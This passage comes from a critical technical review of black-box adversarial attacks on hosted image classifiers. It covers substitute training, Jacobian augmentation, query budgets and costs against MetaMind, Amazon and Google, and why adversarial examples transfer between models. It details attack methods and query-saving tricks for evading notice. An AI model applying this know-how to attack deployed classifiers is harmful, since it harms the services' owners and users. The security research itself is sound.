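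This query count assumes that the attacker keeps the old labels. The printed algorithm labels the entire set in every round, so following it literally would take $n(2^{\rho+1} - 1)$ queries, or 204,700 in this case. CleverHans avoids the repeated queries by sending only the new half of the set to the target. Wang and Ding send the whole set each time, so their version makes 9,300 queries to build a set of 4,800 images. The repeated queries are free when the target is a local network, but they add to the bill when the attacker pays per query.

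Papernot and colleagues reduced the cost by augmenting only some of the images. The first $\sigma$ rounds double the set as before. From then on, the attacker picks $\kappa$ images at random in each round and makes one new image from each. The set reaches $n \cdot 2^\sigma$ images after the first $\sigma$ rounds and then grows by $\kappa$ in each of the remaining $\rho - \sigma$ rounds, so

$$Q = n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma).$$

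With $n = 100$, $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, ten rounds take 800 + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries. The table compares the two counts.

| Augmentations so far | Queries, doubling every round | Queries, sampling after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 51,200 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 |

The attacker picks the images by reservoir sampling, a method for drawing a random sample from a list in a single pass. The attacker first puts the first $\kappa$ images in a "reservoir". For each later image, the $i$-th in the list, the attacker draws a random whole number from 1 to $i$. If the number is $\kappa$ or less, the new image replaces the one in that position of the reservoir. Otherwise the attacker skips it.

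This gives every image the same chance of selection. Image $i$ enters the reservoir with probability $\kappa/i$. When a later image $j$ arrives, the chance that it displaces image $i$ is $1/j$, so image $i$ survives with probability $(j-1)/j$. For a list of $N$ images, the probability that image $i$ is in the final sample is

$$\frac{\kappa}{i} \cdot \frac{i}{i+1} \cdot \frac{i+1}{i+2} \cdots \frac{N-1}{N} = \frac{\kappa}{N}.$$

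The first $\kappa$ images enter automatically, and a similar product shows that each of them also has a $\kappa/N$ probability of being in the final selection. Both papers state the probability as $1/N$, which is correct only if the attacker picks a single image. In the experiment, the attacker augmented half of the 800 images in the fourth round and an eighth of the 3,200 in the tenth.

Reservoir sampling is most useful when the length of the list is unknown in advance. The attacker here has the whole set in memory, so an ordinary random sample would work just as well. Any fair way of choosing the new images would save as many queries, because the saving comes from limiting their number.

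### How well the substitutes matched their targets

In the companion paper, the researchers tested the method on five types of target that they had each trained on 50,000 MNIST images: a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. A decision tree classifies an image by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given pixel is brighter than some value. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training images most similar to the new one and uses their labels to classify it.

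The substitutes were neural networks or logistic regressions, all started from the first 100 images of the MNIST test set with $\lambda = 0.1$. The researchers compared the plain method, a version with sign flips every three rounds, and a version with both sign flips and sampling, using the settings above. The table gives the agreement at $\rho = 9$, which is the percentage of MNIST test images on which substitute and target chose the same label. By the formulas above, the plain and sign-flip versions had each used 51,200 queries by then, and the version with sampling had used 3,200.

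| Substitute | Neural network target | Logistic regression target | Support vector machine target | Decision tree target | Nearest-neighbour target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, plain | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
| Neural network, sign flips | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
| Neural network, sign flips and sampling | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |
| Logistic regression, plain | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 38.44 | 70.74 |
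| Logistic regression, sign flips | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 34.14 | 71.02 |
| Logistic regression, sign flips and sampling | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 41.93 | 70.92 |

Sign flips improved agreement for every target except the decision tree, but by widely varying amounts. With a logistic-regression substitute, agreement rose by 12 percentage points on a logistic-regression target and by 0.28 points on the nearest-neighbour classifier.

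Sampling lowered agreement in most cases, but less than a sixteenfold cut in queries might suggest. On the neural-network target, the substitute with both refinements matched 82.90% of labels after 3,200 queries, while the plain version matched 78.01% after 51,200. Papernot and colleagues conclude that substitutes with both refinements are still better than plain ones. This holds for all the logistic-regression substitutes, but not for the neural-network substitutes of the support vector machine and the decision tree, which fell below the plain version by 2.46 and 14.13 percentage points, respectively.

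The neural-network substitutes matched more of their targets' labels than the logistic regressions did in all but one of the fifteen comparisons. The exception was the support vector machine target with both refinements, where the logistic regression matched 79.20% of labels and the neural network 77.22%. For the neural-network target with sign flips, the neural-network substitute led by about 20 percentage points. The general pattern is unsurprising, since a logistic regression can only draw straight boundaries between classes. But a logistic regression needs much less computation, and the plain version reached its best agreement after only four augmentations, or 1,600 queries.

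Some of the highest figures come from favourable pairings. The neural-network substitute had exactly the same architecture as the neural-network target, which would rarely happen in a real attack. The results on other types of target are better evidence that the method works on unfamiliar models. A neural-network substitute agreed with the nearest-neighbour classifier on 85.67% of images, even though that classifier works in a completely different way. The table has only one figure for each pairing and doesn't show how much it would vary with different seeds or starting parameters, so differences of a point or two may mean nothing.

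The decision tree was the hardest to match, probably because a tree's answer depends on whether a few individual pixels cross fixed thresholds. A step that changes nearly every pixel by 0.1 could cross several of these at once and change the label in ways that have little to do with the shape of the digit. The papers don't test this explanation. The researchers suggest instead that the tree was hard to match because it isn't differentiable, meaning that its output jumps between answers with no useful derivative in between. That is less plausible, because a nearest-neighbour classifier isn't differentiable either and the substitutes matched it well, and because the algorithm never differentiates the target.

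Support vector machines failed as substitutes except when the target was also a support vector machine. They matched 79.80% of that target's labels, but only 11.98% of the neural network's and 11.97% of the logistic regression's. Random guessing among the ten digits would match about 10%. Neither sign flips nor sampling improved these figures. The researchers suspect that the way support vector machines are trained, and the boundaries they learn, may be responsible. They call for work on other ways of augmenting the data.

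That result is odd because the support vector machines in these experiments were linear, as is logistic regression, and logistic-regression substitutes matched a support vector machine on up to 82.19% of images. Linear models of the two types can therefore agree on most digits. The near-chance agreement when the roles were reversed suggests a problem with the augmentation rule or the training, not that a support vector machine is unable to represent the target's answers. The researchers didn't use support vector machines as substitutes against Amazon and Google.

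### Active learning by another name

Machine-learning researchers have long studied a similar problem for a harmless purpose. Labels are often expensive because a person has to supply them, so in active learning the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled in order to need fewer labels.

In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) argue that copying a hosted model is essentially active learning, with the model supplying the labels instead of a person. They use a very simple classifier to show how choosing examples reduces the number needed. Its inputs lie on a line segment, and the label changes from −1 to +1 at an unknown point. A learner that chooses its queries can find this point to within a thousandth of the segment's length in about ten queries, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it,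 while one that receives labelled examples at random needs on the order of a thousand.

Active learning has two main forms. In one, the learner picks from real examples, such as a pool of unlabelled photographs. In the other, called query synthesis, the learner may make up any input. Many made-up inputs are awkward for people to label because they look like nothing in particular, but a hosted classifier labels them as readily as any other. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore regard query synthesis as the right model for attacks in which the attacker knows nothing about the data. They point out that any query-synthesis algorithm that learns a type of model to a given precision is also an attack on models of that type, and uses the same number of queries.

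This allows efficient attacks on linear two-class models using labels alone. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the model's number of inputs and to the logarithm of the desired precision. On a set of 64-pixel digits, Chandrasekaran and colleagues recovered the direction of the boundary to within 0.0001 using 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's price.

Their attack on curved support vector machines resembles substitute training more closely. The attacker keeps a local model, generates a batch of random points, and computes the local model's score for each. The attacker sends the target only the point whose score is closest to zero, then retrains the local model on the answer before choosing the next point. On four small data sets, this took about 5 to 227 times fewer queries than the earlier retraining attack by Tramèr's group. For a model trained on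 a mushroom data set, the number of queries fell from 11,301 to 1,001, but accuracy also fell, from 98.5% to 94.5%.

This method looks for points near the current boundary, where the local model is least certain. The published Jacobian step usually moves points away from the boundary. The step also doesn't check where a new image lies before querying the target with it, although the attacker could compute the substitute's output without a query and send only the uncertain cases. Random points would probably make poor candidates when the inputs are images, given how badly noise performed. But an attacker could make candidates from real digits, using both signs of $\lambda$, and then select among them.

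However, the theory gives no guarantee for substitute training. The results for linear models assume that the attacker knows what kind of model the target is. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say it is unclear how well query synthesis works when the attacker's model is of a different type from the target, as it normally is in the attack by Papernot's group. They also explain that neural networks are hard to analyse because the usual proofs track how each answer reduces the set of models that could still be correct, and nobody knows how to do this well for deep networks. Even for simpler models, active learning sometimes needs as many labels as random sampling.

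Substitute training doesn't fit neatly into either form of active learning. The attacker generates nearly all the inputs, as in query synthesis, but derives them all from real images. Chandrasekaran and colleagues class it with methods that rely on extra information, "such as a subset of the training data". That example doesn't quite fit the attack, whose seeds came from the MNIST test set or were drawn on a laptop trackpad, but the seeds are still extra information.

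It is unclear how much of the success is due to the seeds. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that if attackers could copy complex models with a handful of queries, the same techniques should let active learning work with equally few labels, but researchers in that field report less impressive results. The paper concludes that much of the reported success of model copying comes from the data that attackers already have, and that researchers should look much more closely at attackers who have little or none.

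The substitutes became more accurate over successive rounds of Jacobian-based augmentation, but the researchers kept the number of passes through the data fixed while the data grew. If the batch size stayed the same, a network trained after six rounds of augmentation received 64 times as many parameter updates as the one trained on the seeds alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training rather than well-chosen queries, which could be tested by training on the seeds alone for longer. A second control would give the attacker the same number of real digits, labelled by the target, to show how far synthetic images fall short of real ones.

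## The attacks on models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles*, an early version of the paper, attacked MetaMind's classifier with the simplest form of the method, with a positive step in every round and no sampling. The later attacks on Amazon and Google caused misclassifications more often, even with an eighth as many labels.

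### MetaMind's digit classifier

MetaMind held back a tenth of the 50,000 uploaded images to check its model and trained it on the other 45,000 or so. The model classified 94.97% of the held-back images correctly. The researchers could not improve on this figure because customers could not change the architecture or the training settings.

The substitute was an ordinary convolutional network. Its first two layers slid small filters across the image, 32 in the first layer and 64 in the second, to detect local patterns such as strokes and corners. Two layers of 200 units combined these patterns, and a last layer produced a probability for each of the ten digits. The researchers trained one copy from MNIST test images and another from the hundred digits that one of them had drawn on a trackpad. Each copy went through six rounds of augmentation with $\lambda = 0.1$.

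The table shows how accurately the two substitutes classified real MNIST test images as their training sets grew. The counts of labelled images are calculated assuming 100 seed images.

| Augmentations so far | Images labelled by the target | Accuracy, MNIST seeds | Accuracy, hand-drawn seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| 1 | 200 | 41.37% | 19.89% |
| 2 | 400 | 65.38% | 29.79% |
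| 3 | 800 | 74.86% | 36.87% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 80.36% | 40.64% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 79.18% | 56.95% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 81.20% | 67.00% |

The substitute seeded with MNIST digits had almost stopped improving by the fourth round. The last 4,800 labels, three quarters of the total, raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The substitute seeded with hand-drawn digits started more slowly but gained 26 points in the last two rounds, so it might have improved further with a seventh round, which would have taken another 6,400 labels.

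A real attacker could not have produced this table, because it compares the substitutes' answers with the correct labels of 9,850 test images. It also doesn't show how closely the substitutes copied the target, because a substitute that learned the target's mistakes would have lower accuracy. The difference is probably small, since the target was right about 95% of the time.

The researchers then used the finished substitutes to apply the fast gradient sign method to all 10,000 MNIST test images. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the images crafted on the MNIST-seeded substitute and 78.72% of those crafted on the hand-drawn one. The two substitutes differed by 14 points in accuracy but by less than 6 in transfer rate. The hand-drawn seeds also gave somewhat lower transfer rates at most other values of $\epsilon$, but not at $\epsilon = 0.2$.

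An attacker whose substitute misclassifies a third of ordinary digits can therefore do nearly as much damage as one with a much more accurate substitute. This fits the aim of Papernot and colleagues, who wanted to copy the target's decision boundaries, though the experiment measured accuracy and transfer, not the boundaries themselves.

### Whether the MetaMind attack took 6,400 queries or 9,600

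The paper gives the number of labelled inputs as $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$. This is right for the hand-drawn seed set, which had 100 images. But the paper also says the MNIST seed set, used in the run that produced the 84.24% result, had 150 images, which would give $150 \times 2^6 = 9{,}600$ labelled inputs.

According to one version of the paper, the researchers used 100 of the 150 images for training and kept 50 for validation, to check the substitute on images outside its training set. This resolves most of the difficulty. Only the training images need augmenting, so the set would have grown from 100 to 6,400 in this run as well. The abstract of November 2016 also gives 6,400 labels alongside the rate of 84.24%.

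The lower figure is therefore more likely. If the target also labelled the 50 validation images, the total is 6,450. A reader who sees only the description of a 150-image seed set will calculate 9,600, and won't notice the mistake from the table of accuracies because its caption also refers to 150 examples.

Resubmitting the whole set in every round, as the printed algorithm does, would have raised the total to 12,700.

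### Why so many digits became 4s and 8s

The researchers also tabulated the target's labels by true digit at four values of $\epsilon$, because the transfer rate doesn't show which wrong labels the target assigned. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, the target classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. As $\epsilon$ grew, it classified most altered images as either 4 or 8, regardless of the digit they showed.

Papernot and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Neural networks may put adversarial images in these classes more readily, as an earlier study of theirs found. MetaMind might have combined the votes of several classifiers. Or the altered images might share a property of real 8s, such as having many inked pixels.

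The last suggestion fits what the fast gradient sign method does to a digit. If the researchers or the service clipped the pixel values, the attack could only add ink to the blank background, which would surround the digit with grey specks. An 8, with its two closed loops, has more ink than most digits. This would not explain the 4s.

The drift also affects how to interpret MetaMind's 84.24% transfer rate. A classifier that answered "8" to every altered image would be wrong about 90% of the time, because about a tenth of the test images are 8s. One that answered only "4" or "8" would be wrong at least 80% of the time. MetaMind's rate is close to these figures, so a high transfer rate could result from a classifier breaking down and giving a couple of default answers as easily as from a precise attack on the boundary between, say, 3 and 5.

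Either failure is bad for a company that relies on the classifier, since a person can still read the digits. But the difference matters for the claim that the substitute had learned the target's boundaries, because a rough substitute may be enough to make a classifier collapse. A simple control would be to change every pixel by 0.3 in a random direction and count the target's errors. Szegedy's group included a noise comparison in their own transfer experiments, but the published tables for Amazon and Google have none.

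The drift also matters to an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. The images would usually have made MetaMind's model classify a 3 as an 8, but almost never as a 9.

### A traffic-sign classifier trained in the laboratory

The researchers repeated the attack on a classifier of German traffic signs to see whether it worked on images other than digits. They trained this target themselves, on 35,000 colour photographs of 43 types of sign. They resized each image to 32 by 32 pixels, giving 3,072 red, green and blue values in total.

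The attacker trained three substitutes, all for six rounds with $\lambda = 0.1$. Two started with 1,000 seed images from the test set and reached 71.42% accuracy, and the third started with 500 and reached 60.12%. The attacker used this many seeds because inputs with more components seemed to need more.

At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the substitutes misclassified more than 98.98% of the altered signs that the researchers had crafted on them. The target misclassified only 64.24% to 69.03% of the signs, depending on the substitute.

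Adversarial examples made with the substitute trained from 500 seeds transferred at least as well as those made with the two trained from 1,000, even though that substitute was 11 points less accurate. One of the other two had the same layers, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. The result agrees with the one for hand-drawn digits, though each condition seems to have had only one training run.

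The query budget looks much less impressive here than against MetaMind. By the doubling formula, six rounds turn 1,000 seeds into 64,000 labelled images and 500 seeds into 32,000. The target was trained on 35,000 images, so an attacker with the larger seed set would have requested nearly twice as many labels as the owner needed. Querying for labels takes less effort than collecting and labelling photographs, but a defender is much more likely to notice 64,000 queries than 800.

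When $\epsilon$ was below 0.3, altered signs transferred more often than digits altered with the same $\epsilon$. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of inputs for signs (3,072, compared with 784 for digits), in line with the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

The values of $\epsilon$ for the signs and the digits may not be directly comparable. Before training, the researchers subtracted the mean from the sign images and divided by the standard deviation. If they applied $\epsilon$ to these rescaled values, then 0.3 means three tenths of a standard deviation for the signs but three tenths of the whole brightness range for the digits. The same $\epsilon$ would then probably have altered the signs less than the digits, which would make the attack on the signs stronger than it appears from the values of $\epsilon$ alone.

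In this trial, the researchers knew what sort of network they were attacking. The target had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and the substitutes had a similar design with mostly smaller layers. The result shows that the method can work on colour images with many classes, but it is weaker evidence than the MetaMind trial that the method works on an unfamiliar target.

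### Amazon and Google

For the attacks on Amazon and Google, the researchers returned to MNIST. They gave both services the same file of training images, with pixel values cut to eight decimal places. Amazon let users change the data transformations, maximum model size, number of training passes and a few other settings, but the researchers did not change them. Amazon's classifier correctly classified 92.17% of the MNIST test images. Google's interface reported 92% accuracy for its classifier.

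Papernot and colleagues trained both a neural network and a logistic regression as substitutes for each service, starting from 100 MNIST test images. They measured the transfer rate after three and six rounds of plain augmentation, and after six rounds with the two refinements from the companion paper, sign flips and sampling. All rates in the table are for $\epsilon = 0.3$.

| Queries | Augmentation | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
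|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Three rounds, plain | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | Six rounds, refined | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Six rounds, plain | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The column headings name the substitute, not the target. The abstract's figures of 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google both come from logistic-regression substitutes trained with 800 labels. These were the best results with that many labels, but training with more labels raised the rates to as high as 96.78% against Amazon and 97.72% against Google.

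At 800 queries, the logistic regression substitute beat the neural network by almost 9 points on Amazon's classifier and by more than 4 on Google's. At 6,400, the neural network was ahead on both. Here, an attacker limited to few queries would have done better with logistic regression, but could not have counted on this without knowing what type of model Amazon had trained. Judging by Amazon's documentation, that model was probably a logistic regression too.

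Compared with the plain method at 800 queries, the refined version raised three of the four transfer rates by 7 to 9 points. But it used two and a half times as many queries, so some of the gain could have come from the extra labels alone. Compared with the plain method at 6,400 queries, it used less than a third of the labels. Against Amazon's model, its transfer rate was 1.10 points lower with the neural-network substitute and 0.60 points lower with the logistic regression substitute. Against Google's, it was 5.60 points lower with the neural network and 5.67 points higher with logistic regression.

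The refinements reduced the number of queries in every case, but usually lowered the transfer rate. They did not help the logistic regression substitute used against Amazon, which already had a transfer rate of 96.19% after 800 queries. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to how quickly such substitutes converge. The three rates in that column differ by at most 0.6 points, and an attacker would have gained almost nothing by continuing after the third round.

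The table doesn't include a plain run stopped at 1,600 queries, which would have been a fairer comparison for the refined version at 2,000. It also doesn't show the effect of each refinement separately. Judging by the image counts, the alternating sign looks more important here than in the nine-round trials on local targets. The refined run's first three rounds bring the set to 800 images, and the next three add 400 each. If the sign flipped after three rounds, as in those trials, 1,200 of the 2,000 labelled images came from negative steps, which usually move an image towards the substitute's boundary.

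The results for Google are harder to interpret. Papernot and colleagues call its model somewhat more robust than Amazon's, which holds for four of the six pairs of figures in the table. In the other two, Google's model made more errors than Amazon's, once against the neural network substitute at 6,400 queries and once against the logistic regression substitute at 2,000. Oddly, the logistic regression also did much worse with 6,400 labels than with 2,000. The refinements may explain this, but the table gives only one result for each condition, and a second run with different seeds might have moved a figure by several points.

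The most direct comparison of the three services is at 6,400 labels, with a neural-network substitute and $\epsilon = 0.3$. In that setting, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits, Amazon's 96.78% and Google's 97.17%. MetaMind's was the only model the researchers knew to be a deep network. They suspected that Google, like Amazon, used a shallower type of model, but they could not check.

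### What counts as a success

The researchers altered each of the 10,000 MNIST test images once and counted an error whenever the hosted classifier misclassified the altered image, even if the substitute had classified it correctly.

The target's mistakes on unaltered images could inflate the rates, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let $a$ be the target's accuracy on unaltered images and $t$ the published transfer rate. The share of originally correct images that the attack spoiled, $r$, is smallest if every image the target had misread before stayed wrong. It is largest if as many of those images as possible became right. So

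$$\frac{t - (1 - a)}{a} \;\leq\; r \;\leq\; \min\!\left(1, \frac{t}{a}\right).$$

$r$ must be at least 95.9% for the published rate of 96.19% against Amazon. It lies between 88.0% and 96.7% for the 88.94% against Google. It lies between 83.4% and 88.7% for the 84.24% against MetaMind, if the classifier was as accurate on the test images as on the ones MetaMind held back. The correction lowers the published rates by at most about one point, and the true effect on images the classifiers had labeled correctly may well have been larger than the published figures.

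The companion paper is slightly inconsistent about what counts as transfer. Its formula counts images whose label from the target changes when the attacker alters them, while its tables report altered images that the target misclassifies. The two counts can differ only for images that the target already misclassified before the alteration. For example, a 5 that the target classifies as a 6 both before and after is included in the tables' count but not the formula's.

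The test images also included the seeds, which the substitute had seen in training. The seeds made up 1% of the test images in the Amazon and Google attacks. Even if the target misclassified all of them, leaving them out would lower Amazon's 96.19% misclassification rate by only 0.04 percentage points.

Counting any wrong digit as a success has a larger effect than either of these details. The published rates are only an upper limit for an attacker who needs one specific wrong answer, such as a larger amount on a cheque.

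However, the rates come from a single attempt per image. An attacker who could submit several versions of the same digit, made with different values of $\epsilon$ or different substitutes, would need only one of them to work.

### The price of 800 labels

When Amazon launched its service, it charged $0.10 per 1,000 predictions, according to TechRadar's *Amazon has an answer to IBM BlueMix Analytics*. At that rate, the 800 labels used to reach the 96.19% misclassification rate cost 8 cents, the refined attack's 2,000 labels cost 20 cents, and the plain attack's 6,400 labels cost 64 cents.

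Customers who wanted immediate predictions also paid to keep the model available. Amazon's guide *Requesting real time predictions* describes this as a capacity charge based on the model's size, and TechRadar gives the rate as $0.001 per hour for every 10 megabytes. A logistic regression with fewer than 8,000 parameters should fit easily into 10 megabytes, though Amazon's data transformations might have enlarged the model. If it did fit, a ten-hour attack would have added about one cent to the bill.

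Building the target was also cheap. A guide to the service published by O'Reilly lists a price of $0.42 per hour of computing time for data analysis and model building, and the researchers' model took a few minutes to train. Measuring how well the attack worked cost them more than carrying it out, because they tested six sets of 10,000 altered test images against Amazon and the predictions for each set cost a dollar.

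These are the prices charged to the model's owner. Anyone else would more likely reach the model through a product built on it, which might charge more, as resold models on Google's service did, or nothing. At prices this low, the sampling refinement saves little money. Cutting 6,400 queries to 2,000 saved 44 cents on Amazon. The refinement is useful in practice for staying below a quota or attracting less attention, which is also why Papernot and colleagues propose it.

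The researchers disclosed the attacks to the three companies. The interfaces had worked as intended, so an ordinary software patch could not have repaired the models. A company would have had to train its models differently or restrict who could query them. The researchers tried retraining the Google classifier on adversarial images, but this did not stop the attack.

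## Why examples made on the substitute also fool the target

The attack involves two kinds of transfer. The attacker trains the substitute on labels from the target, so the substitute learns some of what the target has learned. Researchers call this knowledge transfer. The attacker then alters images to fool the substitute, and the target often misclassifies them too. Papernot and colleagues call this adversarial sample transferability, which is measured by the transfer rate.

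Transfer also differs from agreement between the two models' labels on ordinary images. Two models could give every unaltered digit the same label and still fail on different altered ones. An inaccurate substitute can also produce adversarial examples that fool the target, as the one built from hand-drawn digits did with MetaMind's classifier.

Papernot and colleagues separate transfer within one type of model, such as from one neural network to another, from transfer across types, such as from a neural network to a decision tree. Their tables count every altered image that the receiving model misclassifies. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues use a stricter count, which includes an image only if both models classified the original correctly and the altered version fooled the model it was made on. This leaves out the receiving model's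 ordinary mistakes and attacks that failed on the first model.

### Transfer between five types of classifier

In May 2016, Papernot and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST without any substitute training. They used neural networks, logistic regressions, linear support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and had full access to all of them.

To measure transfer between models of the same type, they split the training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each type on each set, 25 models in all. They then altered the 10,000 test images to fool each model in turn and tested the altered images on the other four models of its type. Where they could, they strengthened the attacks until nearly every altered image fooled the model it was made to fool. For the fast gradient sign method, this meant setting $\epsilon = 0.3$.

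Logistic regressions misclassified more than 94% of the adversarial images made on one another, and neural networks at least 49%. The other three types of model were more resistant. The result for logistic regression is the least surprising, because its training problem has no false optima, so two models trained on similar digits should end up with similar weights. The transfer between neural networks is more surprising, because their training has many different solutions and these networks had no training images in common.

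To test transfer between model types, the researchers trained one model of each type on all 50,000 images and added an ensemble of the five that decided by vote. They also tried to make the alterations equally large, at an average of 11.5% of the brightness range per pixel. The fast gradient sign method reached this average with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Without clipping, it would have changed the average pixel by 25%, so more than half of the intended change was probably lost on pixels that were already at minimum or maximum brightness.

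Images made on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time, the decision tree 87.42% and the ensemble 44.14%. The neural network was much harder to fool, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. That range seems to include images made on the neural network itself, so the highest rate for images made on other types of model may be lower than 38.27%.

The neural network's results were too uneven to fit the researchers' initial hypothesis that both kinds of transfer are consistently strong. This matters to an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the target is. Papernot and colleagues note that logistic regression was a better source of adversarial examples than the neural network, except when the victim was a neural network. The 84.24% rate against MetaMind doesn't contradict the low rates here, because it came from attacking one neural network with another,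 at a slightly larger $\epsilon$. The exception for neural-network victims suggests that a logistic-regression substitute might have done badly against MetaMind.

Decision trees resisted examples made on other trees fairly well, which Papernot and colleagues attributed to trees having no gradients. But trees were the most easily fooled by examples made on other types of model, at rates of 47.20% to 89.29%. The size of the alterations may explain this better. The researchers could not adjust their attack on trees, and it changed pixels by only 1.05% on average, about a tenth as much as the other attacks. Such a small change may be just enough to cross a threshold in one tree without reaching the thresholds in another.

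Demontis, Melis and colleagues later found supporting evidence in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018). They examined random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found one tree that separated 8s from 9s by whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. An attack on another model had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which was enough to change the tree's classification. When an attack crosses such thresholds by accident, the target's errors are little evidence of whether the two models have learned anything similar.

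### The gradient-sign test

If the loss gradients of the substitute and the target had the same signs for an image, the fast gradient sign method would change the image in the same way using either model. Papernot and colleagues therefore conjecture that adversarial examples transfer because similar networks have highly correlated gradient signs.

They tested this on a target they had trained themselves, so they could compute its gradients as well as the substitute's. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, let $p_{ij}$ be the share of images for which the substitute's sign is plus, $q_{ij}$ the same share for the target, and $r_{ij}$ the share for which both are plus. If the two signs have nothing to do with each other, $r_{ij}$ should be close to $p_{ij}q_{ij}$. The researchers added up the departures from this over the whole image:

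$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{N\,(r_{ij} - p_{ij}q_{ij})^2}{p_{ij}q_{ij}},$$

where $N$ is the number of images. The scores for their nine substitutes ran from 61,403 to 88,813, while a pair of random sign matrices scored 596. They concluded that the signs of each substitute and the target were highly correlated.

The scores rule out independence, but they don't measure how often the signs agree. The table shows how much a single pixel would add to the score in several hypothetical cases, with $N = 10{,}000$ and no sampling error.

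| Behaviour of the two signs at the pixel | Signs agree | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Each plus half the time, unrelated | 50% | 0 |
| Each plus half the time, slight tendency to match | 55% | 25 |
| Each plus half the time, slight tendency to differ | 45% | 25 |
| Each plus 90% of the time, unrelated | 82% | 0 |
| Each plus 90% of the time, always the same | 100% | 100 |
| Each plus 10% of the time, always the same | 100% | 8,100 |

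If every pixel behaved as in the second row, the total would be 19,600, over thirty times the random score, even though the signs would differ 45% of the time. The third row gives the same total because the formula squares the difference, but in that case the substitute's signs would be slightly worse than random ones for attacking the target.

The fourth row shows a more basic problem with Papernot and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples would not transfer if the signs were independent. Two models whose signs at a pixel are both usually positive, whatever the image, will usually agree there even if their signs are statistically independent. That agreement helps the attacker, but the test does not count it.

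The published scores show the same weakness. Substitute A had the lowest score, 61,403, but the highest transfer rate, 75.74% at $\epsilon = 0.4$. Substitute G had the highest score, 88,813, and a transfer rate of 61.17%. A had an unfair advantage, though, because its architecture was a copy of the target's. The paper gives scores for only these two substitutes, so readers can't tell from it whether the other seven follow the pattern.

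The statistics also have smaller faults. The researchers compared their scores with a chi-square distribution with 27 × 27 = 729 degrees of freedom, which is meant for a table of counts with 28 rows and 28 columns, not a grid of pixels. Even the random pair's score is oddly low by that standard, about three and a half standard deviations below the expected 729. The researchers also claim that the probability of 0.99 they report for this pair proves independence, but it means only that the test found no sign of dependence. Even with these faults, the substitutes' scores contradict the null hypothesis by a factor of about a hundred.

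The researchers' maps of sign agreement are better evidence. They show how often the gradients of substitute A and the target had the same sign at each pixel across the 10,000 test images. For random matrices, agreement was close to one half everywhere. For the substitute, it was higher in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and it rose from the start of training to the third round and again by the sixth. In separate maps for each digit, the signs agreed on the pixels that matter for recognising it. The researchers also report that substitutes with lower transfer rates had fewer pixels on which the signs frequently agreed, though they don't print those maps.

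Transfer rates also fell as the substitute's design became less like the target's, which the conjecture about similar architectures would predict. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, rates were 61% to 66% for the five substitutes that differed from the target but kept at least one convolutional layer, and 43% to 54% for the three with no convolutional layers.

This explanation predicts that sign agreement will grow as a substitute trained on the target's labels receives more useful labels, and the maps for substitute A show this growth. The explanation does not account for why two models share gradient signs at all.

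### Decision boundaries that lie close together

Tramèr and colleagues looked at the region around an image instead of a single gradient. They asked in how many perpendicular directions an attacker could push an image and still fool a model. A push along the gradient raises the loss fastest. A push of the same length in another direction achieves some fraction of that, equal to the cosine of the angle between them. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the maximum is enough to change the label, the largest possible number of perpendicular directions that achieve it is

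$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, d\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of input components. The reason is that the squared cosines of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than one. If a fifth of the maximum is enough, for example, there are 25 directions.

Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected networks of similar design on MNIST. They found about 44 orthogonal directions per image in which a change fooled the source network, and about 25 of these also fooled the other network. A random change within the space these directions spanned fooled the source network 99% of the time and the other network 89% of the time. They argue that the larger these spaces are, the more likely it is that the spaces of two models overlap.

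The paper's headline figure of 25 directions is much too high for the kind of network that Papernot's group used as a substitute. Between two convolutional networks, an average of only 2.24 of about 15 directions transferred. Random perturbations within the shared space still fooled the target network 63% of the time, so transfer doesn't require a large one.

In the same paper, the researchers also measured how far apart different models' boundaries are. Starting from a test image, they moved in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the nearest real image of another class, or a random point, and recorded where each model changed its answer. In all three directions, for most pairs of models, the distance from the image to the first model's boundary was larger than the gap between the two models' boundaries.

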